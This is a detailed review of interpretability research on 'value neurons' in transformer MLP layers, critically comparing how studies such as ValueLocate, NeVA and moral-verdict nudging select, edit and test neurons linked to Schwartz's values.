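# Value neurons in transformer MLP layers: how they are found and how they are tested

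## MLP neurons, expressed values and the meanings of "value neuron"

A value neuron is a single unit inside a language model that researchers consider partly responsible for the values the model's answers express, such as benevolence, power or tradition. For example, when a user asks whether to take a well-paid job abroad or stay near an ailing parent, the model's advice will lean towards ambition or towards family. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that a small share of the model's units contributes to such leanings, and that changing the activity of these units changes the advice. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its parts. The studies use models with public weights because the methods need access to every number inside the model.

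Researchers differ in what they count as a neuron and in the criteria a neuron must meet to be called a "value neuron". How much a report of value neurons establishes depends on both choices.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, a transformer holds a vector of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream, or "hidden state" in many papers. Layers of two alternating types update this vector. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also known as feed-forward layers, work on each token separately. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running total of the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's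 vector into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) says that MLP layers contain about two thirds of a model's parameters and do most of the work of extracting features from the text.

A neuron in an MLP layer has an activation, a single number that depends on the text. In the simplest design, the layer computes it by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's input weight, a vector that training has fixed, and applying a nonlinear function σ to the result. The neuron also has an output weight, a second fixed vector, as long as the residual stream itself. The layer multiplies each output weight by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. Write x for the residual stream (after a rescaling step), kᵢ for the input weight of neuron i,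 wᵢ for its output weight and aᵢ for its activation. Leaving out constant terms:

aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of value neurons on this sum. The separate terms are useful because removing neuron i changes the layer's output by exactly aᵢwᵢ. No equation this simple describes how later layers process that change.

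Researchers who study values often look for a single direction in the residual stream, called a value direction, that separates answers expressing a value from answers that do not. If v is a unit vector in this direction, neuron i contributes aᵢ(wᵢ · v) along it, which is the neuron's activation times the component of its output weight vector along v. The contribution depends on both factors, but some methods measure only one, which causes much of the disagreement about which neurons count as value neurons.

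An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B, which several value-neuron studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. That is about 459,000 in all, so even one per cent of them is more than 4,500 neurons.

### From memories to knowledge neurons

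The idea that one term of the sum might have its own meaning owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The input weight is the key, which matches certain texts, and the output weight is the stored item, which makes certain next words more likely. To test whether keys match certain texts, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then searched these texts for patterns and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

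The same experiments also give reasons for caution about interpreting single neurons. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, an early sign of what later papers call polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The neurons in a layer also usually acted together. In every layer, the next word ranked highest by the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron in at least 68% of the examples.

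Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, turned the view of MLP layers as memories into a procedure that value-neuron studies still broadly follow. They picked something the model expresses, found the neurons that contribute to it, and interfered with them. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and facts such as the capital of Ireland. For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its actual level and added up how sensitive the probability of the correct word was to the activation at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most rewordings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact.

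Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by the size of their activations, which takes less computation. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly, so a large activation is poor evidence that a neuron affects the answer. The figure of four neurons per fact deserves less weight than it usually gets, because the team adjusted a threshold for each type of fact until the average number of neurons fell between two and five.

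### Gated layers, and what "active" means

Geva and colleagues studied a model that used ReLU for σ, which turns every negative number into zero. A ReLU neuron adds either a positive multiple of its output weight or nothing, so "active" naturally means nonzero. By that measure, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer.

Most current models use a different design. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed gated layers, in which every neuron has two input weights, a gate weight gᵢ and a linear input weight uᵢ. In the most common version, SwiGLU, the activation is a product:

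aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, takes large negative ones almost to zero, and dips slightly below zero for negative numbers closer to zero. Shazeer found that gated layers predicted text better, but he had no explanation. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

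The sum over neurons keeps the same form, but the activations change because the second factor in the product can have either sign. When the gate product is large and positive, the activation is strongly positive for some texts and strongly negative for others. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the same neuron can therefore add its output weight or subtract it. In an example from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), one neuron reached +2.76 on a line of code full of comparison and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. An analyst who looked only at its highest activations would conclude that it responds to negation and miss that it responds even more strongly, with the opposite sign, to expressions of time.

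The sign of a neuron's activation is also partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both the linear input weight and the output weight of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the activation also changes sign and its product with the output weight stays the same. A rule that counts only positive activations could therefore pick out different neurons in two models that give identical answers to every question.

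*Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ValueLocate method, counts a neuron as active when its activation, summed over the tokens of an input, exceeds zero. This rule treats a neuron at −5 the same as one at zero, although the neuron at −5 changes the residual stream considerably. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) avoids the problem by treating each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign, and counting only the fifty or so largest in magnitude as "on". Small negative activations may also carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports neurons that separate similar sentences by their syntax when the input to the nonlinear function is below zero, a range that many analyses treat as inactive.

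Su and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, write the ungated formula, although the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that they study are gated. This shorthand is harmless for a method that looks only at output weights, but it can matter for one that depends on the sign of the activation. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same shorthand, and the editing rule of its method, NeVA, depends on the sign of each activation.

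### Schwartz's values, and what it means to express one

Dai and colleagues could track the probability of a correct answer, such as the name of Ireland's capital. Values have no correct answer to track, so finding value neurons first requires a list of values and a way to recognise them in text. Most of the studies take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose 1992 theory defines values as broad motivational goals that guide behaviour and that people in very different cultures recognise. He distinguished ten values and arranged them in four groups.

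| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and choice), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of what might upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
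| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The ten values form a circle, in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and someone who cares a great deal about one tends to care about the next. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing power interferes with universalism or seeking novelty conflicts with tradition. Among the broader groups of values, openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The boundaries between groups are not sharp, and hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Su and colleagues place it in openness to change, and they attribute one anomaly in their results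 to "enjoying life" belonging to both groups.

The theory predicts that benevolence and universalism go together, so contributing to both need not count against a neuron. A neuron that raised both benevolence and power would be harder to explain. Yang and colleagues therefore score an unintended rise in a value from the target value's group as less of a failure than a rise in a value from another group.

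Studies of moral judgment use other categories. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, compare permissive and restrictive verdicts on an act, for example when a model completes "Lying to save lives is morally". *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a summary of research presented in 2025, sorts statements into six domains from moral psychology, including care, fairness and sanctity.

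All of these studies measure expressed values, meaning those identified in a model's output using a questionnaire, a judge or the probabilities of answer words. These measurements do not settle whether the model holds the values. A person who holds a value acts on it across many situations and defends it even when that means giving something up. A model instructed to value stimulation will give adventurous advice, but will switch to cautious advice as soon as the instruction changes. Han and colleagues call such expression "prompted", and call it "intrinsic" when the prompt contains no instruction about values. They describe intrinsic expression as a reflection of values that the model learned in training. However, "intrinsic" describes only the prompt, because in both conditions their analysis starts from the same kind of evidence, answers that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, has sorted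 by whether they express the value.

Su and colleagues instead argue that multiple-choice questions show whether a model understands a value, while open questions about everyday situations show which way it is inclined. This is a fair point about test design, but an inclination in this sense is still a score for a piece of text. The answers also don't clearly indicate conviction. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models shift under subjective uncertainty but stay rigid when someone tries to correct them. Researchers can search for value neurons without settling whether models have convictions, because a neuron may contribute to a model's advice either way.

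### Three criteria for a value neuron

Researchers have used three tests to decide whether a neuron belongs to a value. The tests are easy to confuse because papers that use different ones give the neurons they find the same name, "value neurons".

The activation criterion defines a value neuron as one whose activation differs between texts that express the value and texts that express its opposite. ValueLocate selects neurons this way, as does *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, which uses pairs of statements, such as one in favour of helping a stranger and one in favour of looking away. The paper calls a neuron "moral" if its activation is higher for the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of the pairs and the difference exceeds a small minimum. Applying the criterion only requires running the model and recording activations, but it doesn't show what effect a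 neuron's activation has on the rest of the model.

Under the direction criterion, a neuron qualifies if its output weight points along the value direction, regardless of its activations. Whenever such a neuron is active, it pushes the residual stream towards or away from the expression of the value. Han and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both select neurons this way, but they find the direction differently. Since the output weight doesn't depend on the input, a neuron can meet the criterion without ever becoming active on a question about values.

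Under the effect criterion, a neuron qualifies if changing it changes the answer. Knowledge neurons had to meet a version of this criterion. It comes closest to what most people would mean by a contribution, and it takes the most work, since someone has to intervene in the model and score the output. It can also admit too many neurons, because a neuron that the model needs for writing proper sentences will affect its moral advice along with everything else. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* reports that setting some of its sanctity neurons to zero sometimes also made the text less coherent, and that some of those neurons overlapped with punctuation and sentence structure.

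Studies often select neurons by activation or direction and then test the selection by its effect, which is sensible as long as the selection itself is not treated as the test. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) labels neurons as related to ethics from automatic descriptions of what activates them, but leaves open whether they are responsible for any moral output, since only an intervention could show that. Even a successful intervention would not show that a neuron is specific to morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) review earlier work and observe that most studies label a component as moral either because it reacts differently to moral texts than to immoral or neutral ones, or because changing it shifts a moral answer. Only one of the studies they cite also compares moral content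 with another kind of norm, namely social norms.

### A layer with four neurons

A toy layer small enough to compute by hand shows how the criteria differ. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, where the first measures the expression of some value and the second measures something unrelated. The value direction is then (1, 0). The layer has four neurons, A to D. One prompt calls for the value and another calls for its opposite.

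| Neuron | Output weight | Activation, value prompt | Activation, opposite prompt | Contribution along the value direction, value prompt | Contribution along the value direction, opposite prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.2, 1.5) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | (−0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Sum | | | | 3.2 | 0.6 |

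Each neuron's contribution is its activation times the first number of its output weight, because that number is the weight's component along the value direction, (1, 0). The layer moves the residual stream 3.2 units along this direction on the value prompt and 0.6 units on the opposite prompt, a difference of 2.6.

Neuron A accounts for 1.5 of the gap. B has the largest change in activation, twice that of A, but accounts for only 0.6 because most of its output weight points in the unrelated direction. C's output weight lies largely along the value direction, but C accounts for none of the gap because its activation is the same on both prompts. D's output weight points against the value, and it accounts for 0.5 of the gap by being less active when the prompt calls for the value. Which of the four are value neurons depends on the criterion, and we can't apply the effect criterion until we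 specify how the residual stream determines an answer.

### Coordinates that also go by the name of neurons

The toy layer has four neurons, but its output has only two coordinates: (3.2, 5.1) on the value prompt and (0.6, 0.6) on the opposite one. Some papers call such a coordinate a "neuron." But every neuron can add to every coordinate of the output, so a single coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B mixes the contributions of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The coordinates are also arbitrary. In principle, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model would give the same answers with different coordinates. The neurons' activations would stay the same, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues give this as the reason to expect that a single neuron might have its own meaning, and to expect this less of a single coordinate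 of the residual stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb form for singular and plural subjects. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. Nobody has run the same comparison for values, but a hundredfold difference is large enough that a count of "value neurons" can't be interpreted without knowing which kind of unit was counted.

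It is hard to tell which vector the experiments altered in Liga and Yu's study of moral verdicts. Liga and Yu define a neuron in their formulas as a coordinate of the MLP's output at the last token. But they write in their implementation notes that the neuron-level changes used code that runs before a module computes its output, so the experiments may have altered some other vector. Liga and colleagues later described the same study as one that selects MLP neurons.

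The word "value" also has other meanings. Geva and colleagues describe MLP layers as a memory in which a value is the item stored under a key, so Yang and colleagues call the output weight of any neuron a "value vector". Han and colleagues use the same phrase for a value direction. In Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, "value" means expected reward, as in reinforcement learning. Here that is the chance that the model will end up with a correct answer, and a "value neuron" is a coordinate of the residual stream. Setting 1% of these coordinates to zero in one early layer of a Qwen model cut its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to 37%, which is evidence about reasoning but not about Schwartz values such as benevolence or power.

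## Selecting neurons by how their activation differs between opposing values

The easiest way to look for value neurons is to run a model on prompts that call for a value and on prompts that call for its opposite, then keep the neurons whose activations differ. ValueLocate does this for Schwartz's values, following a method from research on personality. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons related to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer everyday questions from opposite sides of each trait, for example once as an extraverted person and once as an introverted one. For each neuron they counted the share of generated tokens on which it was active, and they kept the neurons whose two shares differed by more than ten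 percentage points, which left about 20,000 per trait. They then raised the activations of the neurons associated with one side of a trait and cut off those associated with the other. The model's answers showed the trait about as strongly as when a prompt gave it a detailed description of the person to play.

Su and colleagues reuse most of this design, but they record activations at a different point, use a lower threshold and edit the neurons with a different formula. Each change affects how much can be concluded from their results.

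### The ValueInsight prompts

Su and colleagues built a dataset called ValueInsight, with 640 descriptions of people and 15,000 questions, mostly written by GPT-4o. Each description is at least 50 words long, addresses the reader as "you", and portrays someone who either holds the values in one of Schwartz's four groups or has the opposite outlook. The researchers told GPT-4o to write 80 descriptions for each of these eight types of person, without naming the value or using its key words. Each question describes a dilemma in at least 100 words, on an everyday topic such as family or the arts, and asks what the respondent thinks or would do.

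Each prompt combines one description with one question and instructs the model to forget who it is and take on the described person's perspective, tone and attitude. For each group of values, the model receives prompts that describe the value and prompts that describe its reverse. These prompts elicit what Han and colleagues call prompted expression, part of which may be plain instruction-following. Both sets of prompts contain the same instruction, so a general tendency to obey should mostly cancel out when their activations are compared. The remaining difference includes the two roles' manner of speaking as well as their values.

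Deng and colleagues recorded activations while the model was writing its answer. According to the formulas in its paper, ValueLocate instead records them while the model processes the input (the description and the question). A neuron can therefore pass ValueLocate's test because it responds to words that are common in one set of descriptions, whether or not it affects the answer. Banning key words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a portrait of an adventurous person and one of a cautious person will differ in vocabulary even if GPT-4o avoids the word "daring".

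### From activations to a selection

The selection takes four steps, which Su and colleagues repeat for each group of values:

1. Add up a neuron's activation over all the tokens of a prompt, and count the neuron as active on that prompt if the sum is above zero.
2. Compute p⁺, the share of the value prompts on which the neuron is active, and p⁻, the same share for the reversed prompts.
3. Take the difference, δ = p⁺ − p⁻.
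4. Keep the neuron as a positive one if δ is at least 3%, and as an opposing one if δ is −3% or lower.

If the two prompts in the earlier four-neuron example are the whole dataset, this rule selects only neuron B. Neurons A, C and D have positive activations on both prompts, so their shares are 100% for both values and δ is zero. B is active on the value prompt and inactive on the opposite one, so its δ is 100%. But B accounts for less than a quarter of the layer's difference along the value direction. A and D account for the rest, and the rule misses both because it doesn't measure how strongly a neuron is active.

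Adding up the activations across tokens before checking the sign loses more information. If σ in the formula is Swish, a single token can contribute no less than about −0.28, but there is no upper limit, so one token at +10 outweighs about 35 tokens at the minimum. The prompts are at least 150 words long, so many neurons probably count as active on nearly all of them and show little difference between opposing values. Deng and colleagues counted token by token, which may be why they found many more neurons despite their higher threshold.

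There is also evidence that how often a unit is active is a poor predictor of its effect. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines the features of sparse autoencoders, which are trained models that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Once the analysis accounted for the size of each intervention, how often a feature was active no longer predicted how much the intervention changed the model's output. The paper studies features rather than neurons, and it tests frequency, whereas ValueLocate uses a difference between two frequencies. But ValueLocate's rule also ignores magnitude, which mattered in that experiment.

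### How much chance the 3% threshold lets through

A difference of three percentage points can arise by luck. How easily it does depends on N, the number of prompts on each side, which Su and colleagues never state. The nearest figure in the paper is the average of 3,750 questions per group of values. Suppose that the model received N independent prompts on each side and that a neuron is really active on the same share p of both. The standard error of δ, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is then:

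√(2p(1 − p) / N)

| Independent prompts per side | Standard error if the neuron is active on 50% of prompts | Standard error if it is active on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 (every question used on both sides) | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,875 (half the questions used on each side) | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 80 (the number of descriptions per side) | 7.9 points | 4.7 points |

In the most favourable row, the threshold is 2.6 standard errors from zero for a neuron that is active half the time, and about 0.9% of such neurons would pass it by chance. If every neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B were like this, about 130 would pass. ValueLocate selects fewer than 0.4%, or at most 57 per layer, so the selected neurons can't all come from such a population. Most neurons must be active on nearly every prompt or on hardly any, where chance differences are smaller. Using the same questions on both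 sides would also reduce the noise by cancelling out the influence of the question.

The last row is more worrying. There are thousands of questions but only 80 descriptions per side, and the two sides differ in their descriptions. If a neuron's activity depended mainly on the description, each description would count as one observation, however many questions it appeared with. A 3% difference would then amount to two or three descriptions out of 80. The true figure is somewhere between the rows, but we can't tell where from the paper.

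Researchers can check this by comparing two random halves of the prompts from the same side, where any neuron that passes the threshold does so by chance. Liga and colleagues did this with a different selection rule and pairs of moral statements. In 25 of 28 combinations of model and prompt wording, at most two neurons distinguished the random halves. Between 900 and 1,100 neurons did so in the other three, which all used Qwen models and prompts without the word "morally". Apparently, a threshold that lets through few chance neurons in one model can be far too loose for another.

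Su and colleagues chose the 3% threshold after trying several on Llama-3.1-8B, editing the selected neurons each time and having GPT-4o rate the quality of the text. Lower thresholds selected more neurons, which raised the value scores but lowered the text quality. At 3% the quality had levelled off while the value scores were still fairly high. This is a sensible way to set up an editing tool, but it doesn't establish that each selected neuron's activation really differs between the two sides.

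### The editing rule and its two halves

To test whether the selected neurons affect the answers, Su and colleagues change their activations while the model responds. To strengthen a value, they replace the activation m of each neuron as follows, where γ is a strength that they usually set to 2:

| Type of neuron | New activation |
|---|---|
| Positive (δ at least 3%) | m × (1 + δγ) |
| Opposing (δ at most −3%) | the smaller of m and 0 |
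| All others | m, unchanged |

To weaken the value, they swap the roles of the positive and opposing neurons.

This edit suppresses opposing neurons much more strongly than it amplifies positive ones. It multiplies the activation of a positive neuron at the threshold by 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.06, an increase of 6%. Doubling the activation would take a δ of 50%. If an opposing neuron has a positive activation, the edit sets it to zero, even when the neuron's δ is only just past the threshold. Other methods amplify positive neurons much more. Deng and colleagues add a fixed amount to each positive neuron's activation, and by their formula, a neuron at their threshold gains about half of its 95th-percentile activation on every token. The recommended setting of NeVA, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes each selected activation by 90%.

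Su and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as they increased γ, which appears only in the amplifying half of ValueLocate's rule, so the method doesn't work by suppression alone. Suppression may still account for most of the effect, but its contribution is unknown because they didn't test either half alone. Setting γ to zero would test this, since it would leave suppression as the only change.

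Neuron B illustrates another drawback of multiplying. With a δ of 100% and γ at 2, the edit triples B's activation. On the value prompt, this moves the layer's output 1.2 units further along the value direction and 9 units in the unrelated direction. On the opposite prompt, where someone trying to strengthen the value would most need an effect, the edit does nothing because B's activation is zero.

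The suppressing half is also ambiguous in gated models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. If the code applies the rule to the product, a large negative activation in an opposing neuron is unchanged. If it applies the rule to the Swish factor alone, the neuron contributes almost nothing, because that factor can't fall far below zero. The paper's ungated formula doesn't distinguish these edits.

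### Scores after editing

For the tests, the model answers 100 questions from ValueInsight for each group of values. Su and colleagues prompt it to respond as a real person would, without describing any value, so the edit is tested in a different setting from the role-play used to select the neurons. Another language model then rates how strongly each answer expresses the value on a scale from 1 to 5, and they average ten ratings.

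The paper compares ValueLocate with three earlier methods, LPIP, QRNCA and CGVST, which choose neurons by estimating their contribution to particular output words or by using gradients. None was designed for values. The table gives ValueLocate's score after strengthening each group, then the best baseline score.

| Model | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
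|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.68 / 4.42 | 4.60 / 4.30 | 4.15 / 3.85 | 4.08 / 3.88 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 4.80 / 4.28 | 4.65 / 4.35 | 4.18 / 4.05 | 4.15 / 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.65 / 4.52 | 4.65 / 4.55 | 4.22 / 4.22 | 4.22 / 4.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.55 / 4.45 | 4.78 / 4.65 | 4.35 / 4.08 | 4.28 / 4.32 |

ValueLocate wins 14 of the 16 comparisons, ties one and loses one. Its average lead over the best baseline is about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Results are similar on two existing sets of test items, the PVQ40 questionnaire and ValueBench, so the effect isn't confined to the questions GPT-4o wrote.

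The tables omit the unedited models' scores, so they show the difference between strengthening and weakening the neurons but not how much strengthening raised the original score. For openness to change on Llama-3.1-8B, the score is 2.21 when ValueLocate's neurons are weakened and 4.68 when they are strengthened, a difference of 2.47 points. That is a large effect, the difference between answers that barely express the value and answers that express it strongly. But the neurons chosen by CGVST, a method for finding task-related neurons, give a difference of 2.07 points, more than four fifths as large. Either quite different sets of neurons can shift expressed values, or the two methods select some of the same neurons.

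The comparison may also favour ValueLocate for a reason unrelated to how well it selects neurons. The amplifying factor grows with δ, and ValueLocate selects neurons for their large δ. If Su and colleagues applied the same formula to the baselines' neurons, those neurons were amplified less. A fair test would amplify every method's neurons by the same amount.

A similar doubt affects the comparison with random neurons. Su and colleagues edited 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of the selected neurons for each group of values, and scores rose with the number edited. Editing equal numbers of random neurons made no substantial difference. This is the paper's best evidence that the selection matters, and it suggests that a few dozen neurons are enough for a visible effect. However, more than 99% of neurons have a δ between −3% and 3%, and the editing rule leaves such neurons unchanged. If the random neurons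 kept their own δ, the control edit changed almost none of them, so its lack of effect is unsurprising. The control is informative only if Su and colleagues gave the random neurons the same multipliers as the selected ones, which the paper doesn't specify.

In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the selected neurons are in the middle of the model, around layer 15 of 32, for all four groups of values. This does not show that the model handles values there, because the layers with the most selected neurons may not be the ones with the most influence. Deng and colleagues found most of their personality neurons in the deeper layers, but when they edited only one layer or five neighbouring layers at a time, editing the middle layers changed the expressed personality most.

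### How many neurons differ at all

Fewer than 0.4% of neurons passed ValueLocate's threshold, and Su and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons significantly influences value orientations. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to treat such percentages with care. They measured differences in activation for the Big Five traits with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. A d above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40.5% of all neurons exceeded 0.8 when texts high and low in openness to experience were compared. In a Qwen model of similar size, the figure was 50.1%.

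Studies of personality and studies of values build their contrasts in the same way, but the share of neurons counted as "relevant" is about 40% of a layer with Cohen's d, 4% of the model with Deng and colleagues' rule, and under 0.4% with ValueLocate's. Most of this variation comes from the measure and the threshold. When two sets of texts differ in tone, vocabulary and content, many of a layer's neurons will activate differently, and a strict cut-off will always select a small set of them. A small set is evidence that a trait or value is concentrated in a few neurons only if editing that set produces most of the effect of editing a much larger one.

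Zheng and colleagues tried something close to this. They kept neurons that had both a d above 0.8 and one of the largest raw differences in activation, which left about 700 for each direction of a trait. When they reran Deng and colleagues' method, it selected between 10,278 and 31,790 neurons per direction. Editing the smaller sets gave a score of 9.11 out of 10 for expressing the traits, compared with the 9.43 that Deng and colleagues had reported for their method. Getting nearly the same score with about 3% as many neurons supports the idea that the effect is concentrated in a small set of neurons, but the two teams ran separate tests and edited the neurons differently.

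Zheng and colleagues also tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unedited model solved 75% correctly. Editing the larger sets of neurons lowered that score by between 5 and 66 percentage points, depending on the trait and direction. Editing the smaller sets did less damage on average but still lowered the score by up to 19 points. Deng and colleagues had reported losses of no more than about 4 points on the same test, with the same model and editing strength, so the disagreement may come from how each team ran the test. Either way, selecting neurons only by how their activation differs between opposing traits doesn't show whether they also matter for arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues call their selected neurons personality-specific, but their mathematics results suggest that some of them also affect other abilities.

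### A handful of units and a moral verdict

Liga and Yu used minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in a few words and call for opposite judgments, such as "Stealing to save lives is" and "Stealing for personal gain is". This removes most of the differences in style and vocabulary that complicate comparisons between ValueLocate's long descriptions. They made 284 pairs by rephrasing a smaller set of originals, and ran them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

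For each pair of prompts, Liga and Yu compared the activations at the last token and ranked the units by absolute difference. This ranking uses the magnitudes that ValueLocate discards. In the four-neuron layer, it would rank B first, then A, then D, and leave out only C. They took the top 1, 5 or 10 units from late layers, shifted each by a fixed amount, and measured the logit margin, the model's raw score for permissive words such as "acceptable" minus its score for restrictive words such as "wrong".

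| Units nudged | Pairs that "flipped" | Pairs that reversed with the opposite nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Top 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Top 10 | 100% | 100% |

The details of the experiment support a much weaker claim than that a single neuron can overturn nine in ten moral verdicts.

Liga and Yu count a "flip" whenever the logit margin moves in the expected direction by more than 0.039, even if the verdict stays the same. A shift of that size changes the odds between the two kinds of word by 4%, enough to move a probability from 50% to 51%. The model already favoured the permissive word on 253 of the 284 prompts before any intervention, so pushing it towards permissiveness could have changed the verdict on at most 31.

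Liga and Yu also fitted the direction of each nudge to the outcome. Before the main test, they nudged each unit on its own and reversed the sign for that unit if the margin moved the wrong way. After this step, almost any unit with a measurable effect will push in the expected direction. The reversal results add little, because a small nudge usually has a roughly proportional effect, so one that raises the margin should lower it when applied in the opposite direction. Liga and Yu also ranked the units separately for each pair, so the top unit can differ between pairs, and the 89% does not describe one neuron that controls moral verdicts.

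Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the strength of the nudge on the same pairs they used to report success. They tried six settings, and the largest positive one worked best. This choice came from a companion experiment in which they added a whole contrast vector to ten layers at once. That experiment succeeded on only 20.1% of pairs, and they suggest that editing a few units works better because it concentrates the effect and avoids cancellation between layers. A simpler explanation is that the whole-vector experiment used a threshold twice as high and made a smaller total change. By their formulas, nudging ten units per layer adds a vector at least three times as long, if activations vary about equally in all the layers.

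It is also doubtful that the units are MLP neurons, since the formulas describe output coordinates and the implementation notes don't specify which vector the nudges changed. A nudge applied just before the whole MLP layer would change the layer's input, while one applied just before the final step inside the layer would change neuron activations. Unless the code shows otherwise, the result is best treated as one about coordinates rather than neurons.

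Most of these doubts would shrink if random units, with signs fitted in the same way, had produced far fewer flips. Liga and Yu left this control to future work. The control is especially important in the last layer, one of the two they used, because changing any output coordinate there almost directly changes the scores for the next word. With a low threshold and a fitted sign, a large share of random units might pass. Even units that produce more flips than random ones could be responding to approval and disapproval in general, so the experiment would also need matched pairs about non-moral judgments.

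## Selecting neurons by the direction they write to the residual stream

ValueLocate compares neurons' activations and doesn't use their output weights. Han et al. and Yang et al. select neurons by the direction they write, so they need a value direction first. Once they have it, selection takes a little arithmetic per neuron and no further text. But the selection can be no better than the direction, which the two teams estimate differently.

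### Two ways to estimate a value direction

Both estimates start from texts that express a value and texts that don't. Researchers run the model on all of them and record the residual stream h at some layer. The difference in means is the average of h over the first set minus its average over the second. The alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes the probability that a text expresses the value:

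P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d · h + b)))

Training adjusts the vector d and the number b until the probabilities fit the labels, and d then serves as the value direction.

The difference in means and a probe can give very different directions. Suppose texts expressing a value average 2 units higher than other texts on one coordinate and 0.5 units higher on another. Individual texts vary by about 4 units on the first coordinate but only 0.1 on the second. The difference in means points mostly along the first coordinate because the gap is larger there. A probe puts almost all its weight on the second, which separates the texts more cleanly. A neuron that writes only to the first coordinate would therefore count as a value neuron under the difference in means but not under the probe.

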